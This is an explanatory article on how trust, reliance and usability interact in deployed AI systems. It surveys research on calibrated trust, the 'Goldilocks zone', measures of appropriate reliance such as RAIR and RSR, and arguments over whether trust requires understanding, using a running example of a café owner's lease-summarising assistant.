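# Trust, understanding and ease of use in deployed AI systems

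## What trust and usability mean, and what the "Goldilocks zone" refers to

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is about how people come to depend on AI systems, and whether they depend on them about as much as they should. Usability research is about how well people can get things done with a system. The two are connected in any deployed product because much of what helps people judge an output, such as an explanation, a warning or a request to check the source, takes time to read or act on. Designers who want a smooth product are therefore tempted to remove it.

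A café owner gives a forty-page lease to an assistant that summarises contracts and gets back half a page covering the rent, the term and who pays for repairs. She reads the summary in a minute and signs the lease. If the summary omitted a clause that renews the lease for five years unless she gives notice by a certain date, nothing on the screen would alert her. The developer could link each sentence to the clause behind it, list the clauses that the summary does not cover, and ask her to open the costliest ones before she saves the result. She would then have a fair chance of catching the omission, but she would spend twenty minutes instead of one and might not bother using the tool for her next contract.

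### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and usability

*Trust in automation*, a heavily cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Both uncertainty and vulnerability matter. If the café owner's lawyer reads every page anyway, the owner has little to lose from a bad summary, so trust hardly matters.

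Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how far it deserves trust for a given task and setting. The same assistant may deserve considerable trust with a standard shop lease and very little with a shipping contract under foreign law. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, whatever one thinks of it. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach their goals with a system, so it depends on who is using it. NSF NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, points out that a forecaster under time pressure may judge an AI model by very different criteria from a policymaker studying long-term flood projections.

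Strictly speaking, the one-minute summary is not very usable, because usability includes effectiveness and the café owner did not get what she wanted. Speed and comfort, which she notices at once, are the parts of usability that conflict with well-placed trust.

Any one of these things can change while the others stay the same. An overnight update may replace the assistant's model with one that drops exceptions more often. The screen looks the same and the owner's opinion of the tool hasn't changed, so only its trustworthiness has fallen. Or she may read a news story about a chatbot that invented court cases and trust the assistant less, but still use its summaries because she has four contracts to get through by evening. Ingram (2022), in a doctoral thesis on trust in image classifiers, cites earlier work suggesting that people with a heavy workload may use an automated system even when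 they do not trust it. Reliance can also fall while trust stays the same. She may read a two-page contract herself because uploading it would take longer. Lee and See mention this case, in which the effort of engaging automation outweighs the benefit. If the developer puts a "summarise" button inside her email, with the same model behind it, usability improves but trustworthiness doesn't change, so her trust shouldn't change either, although it may.

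Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, collect evidence that such gaps occur in practice. People often say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. The reverse also happens. In one cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Everett and colleagues also distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive in it. The café owner has only her perception to go on, and she forms it from whatever cues the product gives her.

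Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. They hold that genuine trust needs a trustee with good will or a sense of commitment, so people can rely on software, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people nevertheless treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in another preprint found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say, but not "I trust the moon". This reply does not refute the philosophers, but for the design of a contract assistant it is enough that users hold an attitude of this sort and that it affects what they do.

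### How appropriate trust became the aim

As computer-based decision aids spread in the 1980s, researchers found that users tended to accept the aids' advice even when it was clearly wrong, according to the history in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. Some operators, however, ignored control systems they should have heeded. So the goal could not be simply to increase or reduce trust.

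In 1987, Muir turned this into four recommendations, as Ingram summarises them. The first was to train users in how the machine works and make its decisions easier to interpret. The second was to show them how reliable it is, so that they expect neither too much nor too little. The third was to give the human clearly greater authority over decisions in the task. The fourth was to look for the particular false beliefs behind a user's misplaced trust and correct them in training. These recommendations depend much more on users understanding the machine than on making it pleasant to operate.

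She then tested her ideas about trust in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process and could leave the control task to automation or do it by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that didn't affect overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise took over by hand. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. This last effect accounts for most of the difficulty with the contract assistant, because a user who trusts the summaries will check fewer of them and so be less likely to discover that she trusts them too much.

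In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. For a single output, overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley added a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

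They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. This is often because real dangers are rare, so most alarms are false even when the detector is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose that one clause in a hundred is dangerous, and that the assistant flags 95 per cent of the dangerous clauses and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. In a thousand clauses, it will flag nine or ten dangerous ones and about fifty harmless ones, so about five flags in six will be false. A sensible user will learn to ignore them. A designer who adds warnings to keep trust in check can therefore end up with warnings that no one reads.

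Lee and See combined these ideas, giving examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, meanwhile, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See plotted trust against the capability of the automation. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, which they call calibrated or appropriate trust. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

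Trust that matches capability only on average is not enough. Lee and See also asked for resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions at particular times. A café owner who trusts every summary moderately has poor resolution. She would do better to trust the assistant highly on rents and dates and very little on unusual clauses.

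Lee and See named three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, such as whether an assistant's last ten summaries agreed with the leases. Process is how it works, for instance whether the assistant reads the whole document or stops at page thirty. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. A tenant might hesitate to trust an assistant made for letting agents who want quick signatures. People also infer one basis from another, for example by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust that rests on only one basis can be fragile.

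Ease of use is not on that list, and a tidy interface is no evidence about clause 31. But Lee and See thought that trust grows from feelings as well as analysis, so comfort can still turn into trust. Research on technology acceptance has a different aim, which is to explain why people take up a technology at all. According to Ingram, its early models treated perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use as the main reasons. Ingram cautions that someone who accepts a technology will not necessarily use it appropriately.

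Mehrotra and colleagues found that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust. They credit an early definition of trust calibration to a 1994 conference paper by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined it as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. Lee and See instead compared the system's capability with the user's trust, which they treated as an attitude. Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system improved users' sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The information therefore worked by Lee and See's standard but mostly failed by a behavioural one. Results from a trust scale and a reliance rate can diverge in the same way.

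### Three uses of "Goldilocks zone"

The phrase "Goldilocks zone" comes from the children's story in which a girl rejects porridge that is too hot or too cold. In writing about AI, it is an informal label with no clear single origin. It can refer to a level of trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, an amount of information, or an amount of friction, which is effort or delay that a design adds before a user can accept an output.

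The use of "Goldilocks zone" for trust is the easiest to document. Welcing (2025), a practitioner's blog post on interface design, places appropriate reliance in a "Goldilocks Zone" between ignoring an AI feature and never checking it. Smashing Magazine's *The Psychology Of Trust In AI* (2025) describes the same idea without using the term, as a "middle ground" between active distrust and over-trust, and advises researchers to ask users about more than ease of use.

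On Lee and See's diagram, the right level of trust is a sloping line, near the top for a tool that is nearly always right and near the bottom for a bad one. The "Goldilocks" image can mislead by suggesting a band across the middle, when even moderate trust in a bad contract assistant is too much.

*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful account of this use of the term. It defines an AI system as in the zone when the system is no more persuasive than it is accurate. Allan, Oren and colleagues hypothesised that people already have the mental mechanisms to keep AI there, because they adjust how far they conform to other people. They defer more when a source is likely to be right and when they know little themselves. If the same mechanisms govern responses to AI, the same biases should appear.

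Three experiments tested this on 296 volunteers, mostly women and mostly around twenty years old. Participants looked at pictures of household scenes for either 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions with two options, such as whether the kettle was black or grey. On many questions, the screen first underlined one option as a partner's choice. Roughly half of the participants believed the partner was an image-classifying AI, and the rest believed it was another person; the experimenters simulated both. The measure of conformity was participants' accuracy after correct suggestions minus their accuracy after wrong ones.

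In the first experiment (100 people), participants were led to believe that the partner was right either six or eight times in ten, when it was actually right half the time. They conformed more to the partner with the better reputation, and more after the short viewing, but a weaker memory did not increase conformity to the better partner in particular. In the second experiment (another 100), each suggestion carried a label: very likely, likely, or as likely as not to be correct. Participants followed the labels even though half of the suggestions at every level were wrong, and after the short viewing they conformed more only to the "very likely" suggestions. In the third (96 people), the labels matched the suggestions' actual accuracy, which was 100, 75 or 50 per cent. A weaker memory then increased conformity to the high- and medium-accuracy suggestions but not to the low-accuracy ones.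 Allan and colleagues placed only this third experiment inside the Goldilocks zone.

Participants responded similarly, but not identically, to AI and human partners. In the first experiment, they rated their own memory as less reliable next to an AI than next to an equally accurate person. In the third, viewing time affected conformity to the human partner more than conformity to the AI, a difference that the researchers discuss but leave out of their abstract. Each group had only about fifty people, so finding no other differences is weak evidence that a single mechanism explains both responses. The comparison between the second and third experiments is also imperfect, because short viewing barely harmed memory in the second but clearly harmed it in the third. The finer pattern in the third may therefore partly reflect a greater need for help, and not only the honest labels.

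The second experiment seems the most instructive for designers. People sensibly adjusted their reliance to the signals on the screen, but the signals were false. Conformity depends on how credible an answer appears, so users' good sense can keep reliance in the zone only if the confidence labels are accurate. Allan and colleagues also consider the user's own ability, which Lee and See's diagonal leaves out. For example, a property lawyer and a first-time tenant should not give the same weight to the same summary.

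Allan and colleagues measured conformity and perceived reliability, but not usability, such as how easy or quick the partner's advice was to use. Usability is separate from trust, since a person can have well-matched trust in a tool that is unpleasant to use.

The idea of a Goldilocks zone fits the amount of information a system gives its users better. In UX Podcast's *Building trust in AI*, recorded in 2023, a host asked whether telling people about a system's possible harms could itself harm them by making them anxious. Carol Smith, who leads a trust laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, agreed that there is "definitely a balance". She mentioned studies in which people trusted a system less after it showed them more, though she doubted some of the findings. This is the same idea as the Goldilocks zone, though she did not use the word. The café owner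 needs enough information to judge the summary, but not so much that she has a second document to read. The right amount depends on what she needs to decide.

The Goldilocks zone relates to usability most directly through friction, because added effort by definition reduces efficiency and often satisfaction too. For someone using an AI summary of her lease, friction can range from accepting the summary with one click to following a procedure so slow that she might as well read the lease. The best amount of friction is not necessarily the amount that makes her trust most accurate. If she had to read all forty pages of the lease, she would know very well how far to trust the summary, but she would no longer need it.

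## How researchers measure whether trust is at the right level

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it, but they have to watch what people do to measure reliance. They can judge whether that reliance was appropriate only if they also know which outputs were right. Many studies measure both trust and reliance, and the results often disagree.

### Questionnaires

In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published the Human-Computer Trust scale, a questionnaire for people who use a system that gives advice. Three of its five parts, perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability, cover what users think of the system. The other two, faith and personal attachment, cover how they feel about it. According to *Human Computer trust*, Aalto University's short guide to the scale, these feelings are the strongest indicators of trust, though nobody had yet reported a full validation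 of the scale. A high faith score isn't necessarily good, because a café owner who believes an AI assistant's contract summaries even when she can't tell whether they are right will get one.

Including understandability in the trust score makes it hard to tell whether understanding a system makes people trust it. Suppose a developer adds explanations to the contract assistant. Users then rate its understandability two points higher on a seven-point scale but answer the other four parts as before. If all five parts count equally, the average trust score rises by 0.4 points. The developer could report that explanations increase trust, even though users only found the assistant easier to understand.

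A more careful study would remove understandability from the trust score and check whether the two rise together. Even if they did, that would be fairly weak evidence, because people who like a product tend to rate it well on everything. A better study would test understanding directly, for example by asking users to predict which clauses the assistant will miss, and measure trust separately.

The questionnaire researchers use most often is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) explains that five of the checklist's 12 statements measure distrust, and that researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest. The checklist had no comprehensive validation until *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested it in two studies and found it valid and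 reliable across a range of AI applications.

A valid scale measures how much people trust a system, but not whether that trust is warranted. To judge that, a researcher needs a measure of the system's performance that she can compare with the user's answer. For example, she could ask the café owner how many of the next twenty summaries will be complete, then count how many are.

The usual questionnaire for usability is John Brooke's System Usability Scale, in which users rate their agreement with ten short statements, such as that the system was easy to use, on a five-point scale. Their answers convert to a score from 0 to 100, which measures how usable people found the system, not whether its output was correct.

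### Reliance rates

The simplest behavioural measures count how often people follow the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

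An obvious improvement is to count how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes reliance with coincidence. If the café owner already thought a clause was harmless and the assistant agrees, her final answer reveals nothing about whether she relied on it. They therefore have people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again, and they count only the cases in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, was right at the start. This gives two rates:

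- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switch to correct advice when they began wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose the café owner marks 100 clauses as either routine or risky, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's opinion. Alone, she is right about 60 and wrong about 40. The assistant is right about 30 of the 40 she got wrong, and she switches to its answer on 24 of those, so her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.80. It is wrong about 12 of the 60 she got right, and she keeps her answer on 6 of those, so her RSR is 6/12, or 0.50. On the other 58 clauses they agree from the start, correctly on 48 and wrongly on 10, and she doesn't change her answers.

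She finishes with 48 + 24 + 6 = 78 correct answers, up from 60 on her own, but the assistant alone would also have scored 48 + 30 = 78. If she had accepted every good correction and rejected every bad one, she would have scored 90.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. For the pair to beat the AI, the mistakes that the person prevents must outnumber the good corrections that she rejects:

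$$\text{RSR} \times (\text{cases where only the person was right}) > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times (\text{cases where only the AI was right})$$

For the café owner, both sides equal 6 (0.50 × 12 and 0.20 × 30), so she misses the standard by one clause. She may also be unable to discriminate perfectly. If the assistant's errors follow no pattern she could notice, the best she can do is follow her own judgment or the assistant's, whichever is right more often.

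Final accuracy alone would hide most of this. With the same clauses and the same assistant, very different users could all score 78:

| User | Switches to correct advice | Holds firm against wrong advice | Final answers that match the assistant's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 30 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 100 | 78 |
| The café owner | 24 of 30 | 6 of 12 | 88 | 78 |
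| Cautious user | 18 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 76 | 78 |

A warning about the assistant's errors might help the user who always follows it, but it could easily make the cautious user's decisions worse. The scores also weight all mistakes equally. If missing a risky clause does much more harm than worrying about a harmless one, users with the same accuracy can suffer very different losses.

The two rates have to be read together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of disagreements, regardless of the quality of the advice, will have a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. That RSR looks respectable, but she cannot spot bad advice. The two rates add up to 1 for anyone like her. Only a total above 1, such as the café owner's 1.3, is a sign that someone can tell good advice from bad.

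Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure by asking 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. RAIR was 38.9 per cent with the highlighting and 29.6 per cent without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was about the same in both groups, at 69.5 per cent with highlighting and 71.9 per cent without.

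Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent to mean that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the figures give little support to this. Those participants abandoned a wrong answer 29.6 per cent of the time when the advice was right, and a correct answer 28.1 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, the figures were 38.9 and 30.6 per cent, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people working alone.

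Other experiments also show why one measure is not enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Reporting only one of these measures would have missed either the gain or the loss. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that they got better at telling good advice from bad. An overall score can rise just because people follow more advice of every kind, if most of that advice is right.

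To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers must make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and this changes the behaviour they want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this step may reduce overreliance and could explain why their participants switched so rarely. Asking for the user's own answer first is a well-known form of cognitive forcing, which is friction designed to make people think before they accept advice. The café owner does not write her own summary of the lease before she opens the assistant's, so laboratory rates may make people look more careful than they are in daily use.

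### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

In the hotel-review experiment, explanations affected what people did but not how much they said they trusted the AI. The average rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Still, people who reported more trust followed more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, as shown by their higher RAIR and lower RSR.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation (0.425) between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

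One reason for the gap is that questionnaires usually measure trust in the whole system, whereas each decision concerns a single output. The café owner can trust her assistant in general and still reject its answer about clause 31.

People also compare the system's abilities with their own. Peters and Visser cite work by Lee and Moray, who found that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted their own abilities. Two café owners might both rate their trust in the assistant at five out of seven, but one used to be a paralegal and the other has never read a lease. The former paralegal will overrule it often and the other owner hardly ever, a difference their trust ratings don't show. Workload and the effort of using a tool also change reliance without changing trust.

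Which measure matters more depends on what the researcher wants to know. Reliance rates are the better guide for preventing harm, because harm comes from what people do, as when the café owner signs a bad lease. But most experiments show the advice to everyone, so researchers can't tell from them who would have chosen to open the tool. Ratings of trust and usability may be more useful for answering that question.

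### The measures in use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed how experiments measure appropriate reliance. It narrowed 729 search results from 2018 to the end of 2025 down to 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies used. Thirteen studies reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported agreement fractions and eight reported switch fractions. Raees and Papangelis regard both fractions as measures of reliance, but not of whether that reliance is appropriate.

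A review of 22 studies found no consensus on what appropriate reliance is and sorted the studies into three views. Ten take the "traditional" view, which considers only whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in also considering the person's first answer. The remaining two ask whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

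The choice can change the results substantially. In the café owner's 100 clauses, the assistant was wrong 22 times, and she ended up with the wrong answer in 16 of those cases. In 6 she abandoned a correct answer after seeing the assistant's, and in the other 10 both were wrong from the start. On the traditional view, her overreliance is 16/22, or 73 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 10 shared mistakes, which gives 6/12, or 50 per cent. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the same 6 cases by all 42 initial disagreements, which gives 14 per cent. A reader who compares overreliance figures from different papers without checking the denominators could easily conclude that one product is five times as dangerous as another when users behaved identically with both.

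The findings also may not carry over to real products. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about half listed this as a limitation. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Most of the studies measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence about how a user's reliance on the same tool develops over months.

### Whether trust has a single level to match

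Peters and Visser think the usual view of distrust as the low end of trust is incomplete. They draw on research that treats the two as separate dimensions, in which low trust is a lack of hope or confidence and high distrust is active suspicion and vigilance. A person can have high trust and high distrust at once, like a business partner who pursues an opportunity while watching closely for trouble.

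If Peters and Visser are right, it is a mistake to reverse the scores on distrust items and add them to the trust items. A café owner who values the assistant highly but always watches for missing renewal clauses could get the same middling score as someone with no strong feelings about it. They also argue that reducing trust is the wrong way to correct overtrust, because people will then rely less on everything, including correct output. Users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case. The hotel-review results fit this argument, since lower trust went with more resistance to bad advice but also less use of good advice.

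The evidence that trust and distrust are two separate dimensions is still unsettled. Peters and Visser cite a factor analysis of the 12-item checklist that found them to be related but separate, along with similar findings from online banking and shopping. They also report that few attempts have been made to test the idea in organisational psychology, where the debate has gone furthest. Separate factors can also appear because people respond differently to negatively worded statements. RAIR and RSR don't depend on how many dimensions the attitude has. If healthy distrust works as Peters and Visser hope, RSR should rise without a fall in RAIR, which an experiment can check. Researchers may as well report the trust and distrust items separately, since doing so takes almost no extra work.

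Trust in general-purpose assistants is hard to measure because their reliability can vary by task. The café owner may use the same chatbot to summarise a lease, write a menu and work out how much tax she owes. It might be excellent at summarising leases but unreliable at calculating tax, so there is no single level of trustworthiness to compare with her overall rating of trust. For some tasks, it's also unclear what a correct output would be. Raees and Papangelis note that research has mostly studied classification, where people accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, while the output of generative AI often has no fixed ground truth. A lease summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what matters most, and the owner may keep half of it and rewrite the rest.

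Trust in an AI system does not have to be at a single level to be appropriate. Lee and See wanted trust to attach to particular functions, and researchers can measure it that way. They could give users twenty leases with AI summaries, omit an important clause from some of the summaries, and count how often users notice. They could then repeat the test with tax questions. For open-ended work, they would have to define in advance what counts as a serious error, which is difficult but possible.

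This works only for tasks that someone has tested. A general-purpose assistant will accept almost any request, including many that no researcher has measured, and a model update can make old measurements obsolete. When the café owner asks it something new, she has no accuracy figure and has to judge from what she knows about where such systems tend to fail.

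## The argument that people cannot appropriately trust what they do not understand

According to a common argument, the café owner knows too little about an AI system to trust it appropriately, however good its answers happen to be. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's trust in a system is appropriate only if she has good grounds for expecting it to behave well.
2. She has such grounds only if she understands the system.
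3. People who use modern AI systems do not understand them.
4. Therefore, their trust in these systems is not appropriate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Few people dispute premise 3 if understanding means knowing how a model turns an input into an output. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, and much of it depends on what "understands" means in that premise.

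### Bailey's and von Eschenbach's versions

Mark Bailey made this argument in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, which Scientific American also published as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*. He argues that trusting someone partly means anticipating what she will do, and that trust falls when she does something else. Many AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The most powerful have trillions of these adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the system made a decision. Bailey imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run into the road or swerve and risk injuring its passengers. A human driver could explain her choice in terms that other people recognise, which supports trust, but the car's software could not.

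Bailey's other reason is that people expect others to act as they morally should, not only as they usually do. In his view, training largely fixes an AI system's picture of the world, and the system does not respond to ethical norms or to what anyone thinks of it. The car might therefore treat hitting the child as the best option, even though most drivers would instinctively avoid doing so. Bailey thinks keeping a person in charge of each decision helps, but he doubts that people will be able to step in once AI systems quickly pass decisions to one another.

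The step from explanation to prediction is weak. A driver's explanation after a crash comes too late to help a passenger anticipate it. People can also predict many things they can't explain. The café owner knows that her oven burns whatever she puts on the top shelf, but not why. The moral point is harder to dismiss, because a perfectly predictable system could still do harm. But it concerns what the system does, which people can often observe without knowing how it works. Bailey's picture of AI as untouched by norms is also out of date. Developers now train assistants on people's judgements of good and bad answers, although this doesn't guarantee good conduct in a new situation.

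Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, gives a better reason to care how a system reaches its results. He argues that to trust someone with a task, we need good reason to think that person competent. Competence isn't enough, because a customer has good reason to think a barista competent but merely relies on her. Trust also makes us vulnerable, so we need reason to think the other person will act on our behalf. Von Eschenbach imagines a client who cares deeply about climate change and whose broker knows this. If the broker earns him a good return by investing in coal, he can fairly feel betrayed, even though she did what he hired her to do. To trust her, he needed some insight into how and why she would invest his money.

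Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, makes it hard to see how and why a system reaches its results. One of von Eschenbach's examples is Deep Patient, which researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted illnesses such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms or people did, but the researchers could not say how. He argues that doctors might rely on such a system but would lack grounds to trust it. He doesn't demand a full explanation of how it works, since patients trust doctors without learning the biochemistry, as long as they can see that a decision is competent and serves their interests.

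Von Eschenbach is right that competence at a narrowly defined task is not enough. But the client could discover the coal by looking at what the broker bought, so the example doesn't show that he must see inside her mind. Von Eschenbach's criminal justice example is similar. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. ProPublica had no access to the formula and found this by comparing the scores with what the defendants went on to do. Other researchers have since questioned its conclusion about racial bias and raised further concerns that are difficult to examine because the program is secret. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from a system's outputs about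 whose interests it serves, but they may struggle to settle a dispute without seeing more of the system.

### Grounds and luck

Premise 1 requires more than a match between trust and trustworthiness. Suppose the café owner trusts her contract assistant highly because its pages look professional, and the assistant happens to be excellent. Her trust is at the right level, but only by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of a bad cause is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a developer with a large budget can afford both, but the interface doesn't make the model's answers right. Trust that comes from the interface is unwarranted even if the model never fails. Mehrotra and colleagues accordingly note that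 appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Strictly speaking, premise 1 is therefore false if appropriate trust just means trust at the right level. But trust that is at the right level by luck won't stay there when the system gets better or worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. If the developer puts a worse model behind the same screen, a user who judged the assistant by its results should come to trust it less, while a user who judged it by its looks will not. A careful user may also miss the decline if the new errors are hard to see, so the test partly measures how visible the errors are. For trust to stay at the right level as systems change, it must depend in some way on how good they are, and to that extent premise 1 is reasonable.

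### Three things that "understand" can mean

A person can understand an AI system in at least three ways:

- She can know the mechanism, which is how the system turns an input into an output. For the contract assistant, this would include why it left clause 31 out of the summary.
- She can know the system's limits, meaning where it works and where it fails. She might know that it handles standard shop leases well but often misses clauses in the schedules at the back.
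- She can know who answers for the system. This includes who built, tested and sold it, and what happens to them, and to her, if it goes wrong.

A machine-learning engineer might know a great deal about neural networks but have no idea how well a particular AI assistant reads leases, while a property lawyer who has used that assistant every day for a year might be in the opposite position. The trillions of parameters Bailey mentions make the mechanism hard to know, but his passenger wants to anticipate what the car will do, which is closer to knowing its limits.

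### Knowing the mechanism

People believe many things on the word of experts whose evidence they could not follow. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. If an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has them, then the layperson has good reasons to hold the belief too, although her reasons are about the expert rather than the subject. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence alone. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer than to think for oneself.

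The café owner can therefore have good grounds for trusting her assistant without understanding it, provided somebody else does. But Hardwig's chain has to end with a person who holds the evidence. If that evidence has to be knowledge of the mechanism, there may be no such person, because, as von Eschenbach points out, even experts may not understand how a deep network works. Deference can justify trust in such a system only if the experts have other evidence, such as test results.

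Doctors often act on such evidence alone. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories have sometimes badly misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the control group.

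This history supports a well-known reply in medical ethics, that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation when people know little about the underlying causes. An opaque system that has done well in good tests can therefore deserve more trust than a transparent one with a worse record, and choosing the transparent one would mean more missed diagnoses. The reply is weaker in fields such as bridge building, where engineers know the causes well enough to predict how a new structure will behave.

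Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that attempts to see inside a system often fail to provide grounds for trusting it. Engineers commonly explain a complex model with a second, simpler program that identifies the features behind a result. For a system that classifies skin cancers, the explanation might list the size, shape and colour of a mole. A doctor can read this explanation, but she also needs a reason to believe it, since the second program may have ignored a variable that mattered. If she needs a third program to explain the second, she will need a reason to believe that one too.

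This regress is less serious than Durán and Jongsma suggest. It does not arise for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions. Engineers can also test an explaining program, for example by altering the colour of the mole and checking whether the diagnosis changes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even an approximate explanation can give people a better practical understanding of a system and help clinicians justify their decisions. Durán and Jongsma also seem to waver on transparency. They mainly claim that trust in an algorithm's results does not require it, but they later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

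Knowing the mechanism may also not be enough. Jacovi and colleagues use the term intrinsic trust for trust that comes from a system's reasoning. It requires a person to understand how the system actually reasons and to already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. Almost anyone can see that a program shouldn't judge a text by its number of commas. But a first-time tenant who saw every step of the assistant's analysis of an indemnity clause would not know whether a competent lawyer would take the same steps, so her accurate view of the mechanism would not give her grounds for trust.

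So premise 2 is false, whether it requires every user to know the mechanism or allows someone else to know it for them. The patients who took aspirin had good grounds for expecting relief, even though neither they nor their doctors knew how it worked.

### Knowing the limits

Premise 2 is much more plausible if understanding a system means knowing where it works and where it fails. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance. Suppose the question is whether a lease renews automatically, and the model is right about 45 of 50 shop leases but only 5 of 50 office leases. A user who knows only its overall accuracy of 50 per cent should ignore it, but one who knows the pattern can accept its answers on shop leases, reverse them on office leases, and be right 90 times out of 100. This user doesn't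 need to know why the model gets office leases wrong.

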